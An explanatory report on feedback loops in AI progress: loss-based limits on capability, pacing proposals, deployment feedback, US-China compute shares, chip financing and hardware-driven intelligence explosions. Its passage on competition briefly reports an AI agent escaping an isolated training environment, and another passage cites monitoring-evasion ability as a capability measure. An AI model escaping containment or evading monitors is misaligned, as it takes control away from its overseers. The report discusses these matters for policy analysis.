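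Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

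A limit based on loss would catch progress that a limit on computing power would miss. Much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently, and loss falls when predictions improve, whether through more chips or better algorithms. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point, although he isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

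Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan explained that loss alone would make a poor limit because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives figures from it. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

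| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that stopped developers at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

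Kaplan's other two objections are that companies could respond to a limit by changing their score through adjustments to the training data or test format, and that they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict and which may be more dangerous. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had raised a similar problem with laws that assume AI improves mainly through larger pretraining runs, since companies were already turning to other methods, such as giving models more time to reason.

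The figures show that loss can't be the only measure, even though a critic of the proposal chose the examples. Pachocki allows for other measurements too. Kaplan would combine general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would be harder to game but also harder to apply. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on the method. If the rule were "stop at twofold", the choice of method would decide whether Anthropic had to stop. Loss also has a practical drawback, because each company measures it on its own code and outsiders can compare only the trends, not the scores. Companies could fix that by agreeing on a shared hidden test, but someone would have to run it.

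### Pacing without a full stop

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found the term "pacing" in the employees' letter too vague to act on. IFP's version of pacing begins by identifying the research activities that could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to products and customers. Progress under this approach could still be much faster than it is today.

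Moving chips to customers would weaken the research loop but strengthen the other two, because the company would earn more money to buy chips and learn more from its users. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control may be happy with that trade. But for someone who worries about a widening gap between countries, the policy could replace a fast way of pulling ahead with a slower one.

For now IFP recommends only preparation. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, and legislation on transparency about automated research. It favours measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, wants governments to go further.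 His *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a response to a joint statement by heads of state in September, calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

The choice between preparing and acting depends partly on how much one trusts the evidence. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR has close ties to the industry and that its assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's share sale. A company that wants investors has a reason to make its technology look about to take off. This incentive doesn't make the measurements wrong, and METR was frank about how uncertain they are, but it is a good reason to begin with compulsory reporting and audits, which impose little burden if the acceleration turns out to be smaller than METR thinks.

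### What slowing down could cost

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so delaying it could mean that some people die before those cures arrive. A limit on internal research would leave existing AI available to hospitals and laboratories, so it would do less harm than a general slowdown. IFP adds that governments might respond with much cruder measures if they are unprepared when harm occurs, and gives a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

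A government could also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let it hold back every company except a favourite. This worry became more concrete in June, when the government forced one company to withdraw its models and then kept its framework for evaluating models secret. Published thresholds that apply to every developer would reduce the danger. Giving officials discretion lets them adapt a rule more quickly but makes favouritism harder to detect.

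The hardest problem is a rival that doesn't slow down. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its research becomes fully automated, and it agrees to keep growing at only tenfold a year. The follower reaches the same point six months later and lets its own research run at a thousandfold a year, the pace of Davidson and Houlden's burst. It would catch up within another three months, nine months after the leader first held back. The explosion would still happen, under the control of the developer least willing to wait.

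Companies face the same problem with each other. OpenAI says that in September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment. Altman and Brockman want shared rules for this reason. Binding American rules could solve the problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China. IFP therefore wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to extend the American lead and allow more time for caution. These aims partly conflict, because China has less reason to accept a limit on research if it expects the United States to use the extra time to stay ahead.

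## Deployment feedback: when use improves the technology

Deployment feedback works only if use yields data or experience that improves an AI system and the improvement then attracts more use. A company could record every conversation with its chatbot and still gain nothing if the recordings don't improve the next version or customers don't care about the improvement.

A company with many customers has two other advantages that look similar to deployment feedback but don't require it to learn anything from those customers. It can spread the cost of training a model over more users, and it has more income to spend on chips. A bank that forbids its AI supplier to see its data still helps pay for chips, though the supplier learns nothing from it. A student using a free chatbot may give the supplier something to learn from without adding to its income.

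Use can improve AI through at least four channels.

| Channel | What use adds | Who usually keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| User interactions | Records of which answers people accept, correct or reject | The company that runs the service |
| Learning on the job | An AI agent's experience of a task or workplace | The customer or the AI company, depending on where the memory is stored |
| Workplace know-how | Better ways to divide work between people and AI | Mostly the customer |
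| Physical data | Recordings from vehicles and robots | The company that runs or supplies the fleet |

If an American hospital works out how to use a Chinese model well, the know-how makes American health care more productive, but the Chinese developer learns about it only if someone shares it. So a country can gain from deploying a model it doesn't own, and the developer may not learn much from its users even if it has them all over the world.

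### When data keeps rivals out

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete for the same customers. Each product has a basic value plus a learned value, which rises with the number of customers the firm has already served until it reaches a ceiling. If firms learn across users, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic from everyone's journeys, a firm that wins the customers in one period has a growing advantage and keeps winning them.

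But a newcomer with a better product and patient investors can overtake a firm that has far more data. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $15 a month to each customer, including $5 from what the firm has learned. A newcomer's product is worth $12 at first but would be worth $17 after a year of serving customers. If the incumbent cuts its price to cost, the newcomer has to sell at $3 below cost for a year, and after that it can charge $2 above cost. It earns back its losses in another year and a half, ignoring interest.

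The ceiling matters for comparing countries because once both firms have learned all they can from customers, the incumbent's extra data gives it no advantage. Sytsma's model has no such ceiling, so a leader with twice the follower's deployment keeps gaining from it at the same rate, however much both sides have already learned.

Products can also learn within users, as a smart thermostat does when it adapts to one household. Customers are then reluctant to switch because a new supplier would have to learn their habits from scratch, but the product doesn't improve for anyone else. Hagiu and Wright find that the winning firm earns less from this kind of learning than from learning across users. Each customer would like the losing firm to stay competitive, so the winner has to offer a better price. When a product learns in both ways, customers also want to choose whatever others are choosing.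 Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though switching to Bing costs nothing.

More data of the same kind is usually worth less and less. If one coding assistant handles 400 million requests a day and another handles 40 million, a mistake that occurs once in a million requests turns up 400 times a day in the first and 40 times in the second, so both companies can soon learn to avoid it. A mistake that occurs once in a billion requests turns up every two and a half days in the first and every 25 days in the second. The larger company's advantage is therefore mostly in rare events, which may not matter much for writing emails but could matter a great deal for driving.

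### A model that learns from the Tab key

Cursor, a code editor made by the American company Anysphere, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

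The training uses reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward from a suggestion is

```
0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

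This method needs fresh data because each update slightly changes the model's behavior, and reactions to the old version are then no longer a reliable guide to improving the new one. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and updates the model again, which takes one and a half to two hours per round. By comparison, most developers of language models released a new one every few months.

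The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that programmers were likely to reject. That is useful to a programmer, but a much smaller achievement than learning to write better software. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people sometimes accept bad code.

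It also measures only part of the loop. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether the better model attracted more users, or how well the same training would have worked with a tenth of the data. The second question matters more for rivals. The method is easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a public reconstruction of it in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. GitHub has also used reinforcement learning to update a competing feature several times. A follower would still need its own users, but perhaps far fewer than the leader.

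Search engines are an older example. A 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, cited by Hagiu and Wright, found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches and that personal information is especially valuable. This supports the idea that use improves a product, but again it doesn't show how large an advantage the biggest company gets.

In Sytsma's illustration of a deployment-led divergence, β, the strength of learning from deployment, is 0.9. If the leader had twice the follower's deployment and enough hardware to support it, this learning alone would put its technology about 87 percent further ahead within a year. With β at 0.2, the figure would be about 15 percent. Neither the Cursor case nor the search study measures β, but they offer little support for a value near the top of the range.

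### Vehicles, robots and practice without users

Data from the physical world is harder to replace. Suppose a dangerous traffic situation occurs once every ten million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a day encounters it every ten days, and a fleet a tenth of the size encounters it every hundred days. The larger fleet can also test a fix sooner. Its lead could last for years if safe driving depends on many such situations and simulators can't reproduce them well.

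Household robots have a similar problem. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that people can operate existing robots by remote control after very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Developers have to collect data in "a thousand different homes" because their algorithms learn so inefficiently. An algorithm that learned as quickly as a person would make much of that data unnecessary. A leader in robot fleets could therefore lose its advantage to a leader in AI research.

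In mathematics and programming, developers need users much less, because models can practise against automatic checks. Developers also use other models to generate synthetic data. For office work, as Patel describes, they buy practice environments where a model learns to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet, and they pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

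A follower can also buy such material. The House report discussed below cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Patel thinks the record so far counts against large data advantages. The three leading companies kept changing places every month or so, with others not far behind, even though people had expected chatbot conversations and synthetic data to let one company pull away. This is good evidence that none of the leaders had gained a decisive advantage from its users, but weaker evidence that users don't matter, because all three had plenty of them. Practice with automatic checks also works best where success is easy to define, and a company can't easily buy a test that shows whether an AI handled a difficult client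 well.

### Agents that pool their experience

Deployment feedback could become much stronger if AI learned on the job as people do, an ability researchers call continual learning. With most AI models, a conversation doesn't change the model, and the next conversation starts with written notes at best. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) compares this to teaching the saxophone to a student who plays once, makes mistakes and goes home. The next student has never touched a saxophone and has to play well after reading notes about the first one's mistakes.

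If developers solved that problem, many copies of a model could do different jobs and combine what they learned. A thousand copies working for a week would together gain about twenty years of experience. Patel argues that this could produce a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if AI never learned to redesign itself. The country with the most AI at work would then gain experience fastest. Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032.

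Six months later, Patel himself made some of the best objections. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might learn almost nothing new. The twenty years of experience in the example above would be worth far less if every copy spent its week on the same kind of task. Patel also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with an early version that works poorly. Other companies would see roughly how it worked and copy it before the first company got far ahead.

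Pooling experience is also harder than collecting it. Much of what a worker knows applies only to one employer. Patel describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a type of immune cell or only looks like one. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so an AI could learn this task in one laboratory and gain little that is useful in the next. Customers may refuse to share what their AI has learned, and a malicious user could try to teach the shared model something harmful.

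Interconnects, an AI newsletter, predicts that longer memory and better retrieval of old information will make systems appear to learn continually. If so, agents could become much more useful without changing the underlying model. This would benefit customers but weaken Patel's argument about pooling, because an agent's experience could stay in files that the customer controls and could give to a competing model.

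By August 2026 Patel had become more confident that a leader would benefit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that the returns to being ahead will grow once deployment becomes part of training. Companies would then want to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it publicly, and under continual learning it would have lost that much experience with customers. Patel also expects customers to become dependent on their suppliers, since replacing an AI that knows their business would be like firing an experienced employee.

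This is compatible with the earlier objections if most of the learning happens within each customer's business. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, such learning creates switching costs but doesn't improve the product for other customers. The supplier could charge high prices for years without pulling further ahead in technology. Big customers would probably get this kind of AI first. Patel estimates that chips run a model efficiently only when they process thousands of requests together, so a separate model for one person could cost a hundred times as much to run.

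People in the industry disagree about when this might happen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the problem may be easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. In August, Patel still described it as a future development.

### Two hours or ten years

A developer can update a small model several times a day, as Cursor does. Businesses take much longer to put a model into their daily work, and longer still to reorganise that work around AI. If AI at work spread as fast as smartphones, the comparison Sytsma uses, adoption would take about eight years to rise from 10 to 90 percent on the usual S-shaped curve. The learning from that use would build up over the same period, or over four years if adoption were twice as fast.

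Smartphones might be too optimistic a comparison, since a company can give its staff phones without changing anyone's job. Patel thinks the comparison is too pessimistic. An AI as capable as a person could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy could hire more without risking a bad hire. Patel therefore attributes slow adoption mainly to what AI still can't do. If that is right, adoption could speed up suddenly once AI can learn on the job, and rivals would have much less time to copy the leader.

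Spending suggests that AI is still at an early stage in the economy but growing quickly. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, at most about half a percent of what the world's knowledge workers earn, which Patel puts at tens of trillions of dollars a year. In December 2025 Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, so growth has at least kept pace with that forecast.

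Revenue doesn't measure the use of models that companies download for free, many of which are Chinese. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year at the leading site for open models. Downloads don't measure how much a model is used, but some American companies use the Chinese models heavily. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

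China may also be quicker to use AI in industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that Chinese policy on general AI prioritizes goals such as manufacturing productivity and models adapted for particular industries. In Sytsma's view, China's ability to deploy technology at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. It is too early to say how quickly companies in either country will turn this use into better ways of working. A new model can be in use in an office within six months, but the effects of changing jobs and management take longer to appear.

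### Whether downloaded models send anything home

American politicians worry that American companies are helping Chinese AI to spread. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere that compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Another House committee had warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later paid for a $5 billion programme to replace it.

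These models are open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt them. A company that runs one on its own servers doesn't have to send the developer its conversations, corrections or customer records. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models through American providers, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. The two companies were therefore not supplying the data or income that Chinese developers would need for a feedback loop.

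Anysphere is an even clearer example. It built Composer 2, its main coding model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Programmers' reactions to Composer 2 may help improve it, and that data goes first to Anysphere, which showed with Tab how to train on such reactions. Moonshot may learn from what Anysphere publishes, but it doesn't get a record of what each programmer accepted.

Chinese developers do get some benefits in return. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and Alibaba can study the published ones. Engineers learn Alibaba's software, write tools for it and report faults. Companies that use a Chinese developer's own online service instead of downloading a model can also send the developer data directly. These benefits are slower and more limited than those of Cursor's two-hour loop, and American developers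 can study the published improvements too.

The chairmen have a stronger case about future dependence. They report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep using a version it has already downloaded, but it might have to pay for the next one or do without it. How much that matters depends on how easily the company can switch models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Replacing models is a much smaller problem than removing network equipment, at least for a company that knows which models it uses.

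### Rules on who may use what

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban might be justified on security grounds, for example if a model tends to write unsafe code, but it would do little to slow deployment feedback in China, since downloaded models return so little data. It could even slow learning in America if companies that lost access to a cheap model used less AI. A ban on an online service, or on vehicles that send recordings to a foreign manufacturer, would interrupt the flow of data much more directly.

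Rules about trusted vendors work only if buyers know who made the model. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model became public after an independent developer identified it. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a standard for tracing where those models came from. The Trump administration has discussed a lighter measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Companies could comply quickly, but disclosure alone might not deter them from using a model that is cheaper and works well.

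The US could also offer a better alternative. The committees want a national programme to develop American open-weight models, because the best one ranked only tenth in a comparison they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes separate legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures could win back users from Chinese models, but developers get little data from models that people download, whether American or Chinese. Promoting exports of online services would be a better way to learn from foreign users, though other governments have most reason to distrust this kind of export.

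A follower has more power over deployment feedback than over the leader's laboratories. It can admit a foreign AI service on the condition that usage records stay in the country and aren't used to train the supplier's models. Its businesses would still gain workplace know-how, but the leader would learn less from them. The leader's companies could respond by keeping their best models for customers who share data, as Patel expects. A country with a large market could probably negotiate, but one with a small market might have to choose between keeping its data and getting the best AI.

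A technical standard requiring AI agents to store their experience in a format other agents could read could let customers switch suppliers without losing months of learning. The standard would be fairly easy to apply to written notes but much harder to apply to changes inside the model. Governments would have to agree on it before companies became dependent on their suppliers, and it wouldn't help a follower that had no good alternative.

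Hagiu and Wright show in *Data-enabled learning* that forcing the leader to share its data could backfire. Companies sometimes sell below cost to attract customers whose data will be valuable later, but they have less reason to do so if they expect to have to hand that data to a rival. Hagiu and Wright give the same warning about privacy restrictions, which can also leave customers worse off. A government that fears permanent dependence on a foreign supplier might still accept this harm to consumers.

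## Hardware advantage: when income buys more computing power

Customers help an AI company even if it learns nothing from them, because it can spend their payments on computing power. More computing power lets the company serve more customers and train better models, which bring in more money. This loop is slower than the software loop because it depends on making chips, building data centers and supplying electricity.

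### From sales to chips and back

Anthropic went through this loop quickly in 2026. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its spending on computing power reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. With more chips, Anthropic can serve more paying customers.

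xAI, a competitor, rented out the chips, presumably because it expected to earn less by using them itself. Deals like this let one company get ahead of another within months, but they don't change the country's total computing power. A country's hardware lead grows only when it gets new chips and has the electricity to run them.

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power than it did a year earlier. At those rates, purchases of new computing power at least double every year (1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2). The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips.

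Part of the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has come from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. They used 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they use about 80 percent of the total. After that, they can't grow much faster than the chip industry.

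Fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8 percent of today's world output. Sytsma treats 10 percent of GDP as wartime mobilisation. The loop can therefore keep up its recent pace into the 2030s only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Investors might pay for part of that growth in advance. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) reports that its model of AI automation supports much larger investments.

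### American and Chinese shares

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 10 to 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. This estimate uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from data on who owns the chips, measures them by electricity use and puts China's share at about 11 percent. An older Epoch AI study, quoted by Human Progress, covered only large supercomputers and gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15. The methods differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

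Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would have had about 8 percent of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents at the low end of that range and 15 percent at the high end.

Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The American lead is therefore at least tenfold in AI income, compared with about sevenfold in computing power. If both countries reinvested the same share of their AI income, the hardware gap would grow.

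But AI income isn't the only source of money for data centres. The data-centre company Introl cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet firms will invest $70 billion in them in 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year in July, so the six Chinese firms probably earn around $10 billion. Much of the Chinese investment must therefore come from investors or from other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services. Even so, $70 billion is only about 7 percent of the world total.

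### A brake that is also a barrier

The hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. At that price, companies run less AI than they would like, so the shortage holds back the leader too. But it also stops a follower from catching up by buying more chips. If the customs-based shares apply to the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.4 million and China about 2 million. To catch up, China would have had to buy nearly all the AI chips made worldwide in 2025 while the United States bought none.

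The present boom suggests that Sytsma's range for μ, the effect of an income gap on hardware growth, is too low. Suppose two countries have equal stocks of chips and spend the same share of their income on new ones, but one is twice as rich. If the poorer country triples its stock in a year, the richer one multiplies its stock by five and ends the year with two thirds more chips than the poorer one. At the top of Sytsma's range, the same income gap would put the richer country only about 7 percent ahead.

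The calculation assumes that factories can supply both countries and that stocks keep growing as fast as they did in 2025. Once the richer country has twice as many chips, its lead stays at two to one unless the chips have made it richer still. AI income is currently a small part of national income, so having more chips does little to make a country richer. It would do much more in the world Sytsma models, where AI can do any job.

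### How long new capacity takes

Sytsma allows 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory. These delays are the basis for assuming that a hardware gap, left alone, would halve in two to seven years.

Data centres can expand faster than that range suggests. Figures from Epoch AI imply that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s at the end of 2025. It had around 1.2 million by early November 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a Chinese site with 81,000 was 7 percent of its size. Colossus 2 was an existing site, so this doesn't prove that a company could build a new one in ten months. According to Introl, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that American data centres take three years, which is near the middle of Sytsma's range.

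Chip factories fit the range better. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later.

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and advanced packaging to join the two. A shortage of any of the three holds up the finished chip, so building more processor factories isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei, China's main AI chip maker. Chinese production should reduce that to 11 times by 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, up from nearly three times.

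Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a roughly hundredfold lead, which matches Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. In 2026 the figure is just under 4 percent. This gap would widen, partly because of American export controls, whereas Sytsma assumes that hardware gaps tend to close.

Electricity is the other limit. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, and if that trend continues, the largest in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. All of OpenAI's data centres together had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

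A country with less efficient chips also gets less computing power from each megawatt, and faster construction can't make up for that. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gets 81,000 H100 equivalents from 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. OpenAI got nearly twice as much computing power from each megawatt. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger will have 74 percent more computing power than now, but will use about twice as much electricity and have cost twice as much.

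### Ageing chips and cheaper answers

AI chips become outdated quickly. If a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, a new chip offers about 3.7 times as much for the money as one bought five years earlier, so a lead built on old purchases doesn't last. Sytsma's finding that depreciation rates hardly matter covers only ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery. In the model, faster depreciation of ordinary capital even helps the leader, because its capital adjusts sooner to its higher income.

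AI chips age quickly, so current spending matters more and past spending less. Because the world's stock tripled in 2025, about two thirds of the chips at the end of the year were less than a year old. Ageing doesn't help the follower as long as the leader also spends more each year, but it makes the lead depend heavily on uninterrupted spending. For example, if American companies stopped buying chips for two years and China could triple its stock each year, China would go from 10 units to 90 while the United States stayed at 72. China can't get that many chips at present.

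Software progress may also reduce the value of a hardware lead. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power could, in about nine months, run as much AI of today's quality as the leader does now, provided it got the same efficiency gains. A hardware lead therefore gives little lasting protection in tasks that today's AI already does well enough.

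But the leader's chips also become more productive, and it can use them for better models or harder tasks. The greater danger to the loop is that prices fall faster than use grows. If a task becomes 13 times cheaper, customers must buy more than 13 times as much of it for income to rise. So far they have moved on to more demanding uses, and the rising rents show that computing power has not lost its value. That could change if most customers decided that last year's cheap model was good enough. Falling prices would then reduce the income that pays for chips, which would weaken the loop.

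### Borrowed money and flat sales

Much of the money in the loop doesn't yet come from customers. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Investors covered the difference because they expect future income, so spending in the loop can exceed revenue for as long as they keep expecting it.

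The cloud companies that rent out the chips are in a stronger position, but they also borrow. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, nearly a third of the roughly $1 trillion the world spends on AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI finds that capital spending already takes most of these companies' operating profits. That leaves them little room to pay for faster growth themselves.

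The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company's sales then disappoint, the chip maker loses an investment and a customer. Debt speeds up the loop in good times but could stop it abruptly in a downturn. Existing chips would keep running after a crash, so the leader's advantage would stop growing before it began to shrink.

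Reports of flat sales at OpenAI are weaker evidence against the loop than they first appear. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. But OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its third-quarter revenue was almost three times what it was a year earlier. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explains that a widely reported figure of $70 billion in September was not comparable because it counted sales through partners in full.

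Two months of slow sales at one company mean little for a country, because its other AI companies may have won the customers. If sales stalled across the industry for a year, lenders would have good reason to withdraw, which could break the loop.

### When AI designs and builds the chips

In the loop described so far, income from AI pays for chips that people design and make. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* by Forethought describes two further loops in which AI does that work. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML and designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows without human labour.

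| Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip research | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

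The odds are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict, but the reasoning behind them is easier to judge. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories, so the real return would be lower, though it could be much lower and still exceed one doubling. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design raises the return above one doubling.

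These loops could keep an explosion going when software alone could not, because their gains multiply together. Suppose that doubling the AI research workforce yields only 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. Progress on fixed chips would then slow down, because each doubling of the workforce yields less than one doubling of efficiency. If the same doubling also yields 0.5 doublings of chip efficiency, effective compute doubles 1.3 times and progress speeds up, though each round has to wait for new chips. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip research together and about 90 percent for all three loops.

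Such an explosion would probably begin slowly. Chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, so AI companies have little data to train on. Hardware experiments also need physical equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. After that, industrial growth could accelerate until natural resources became scarce.

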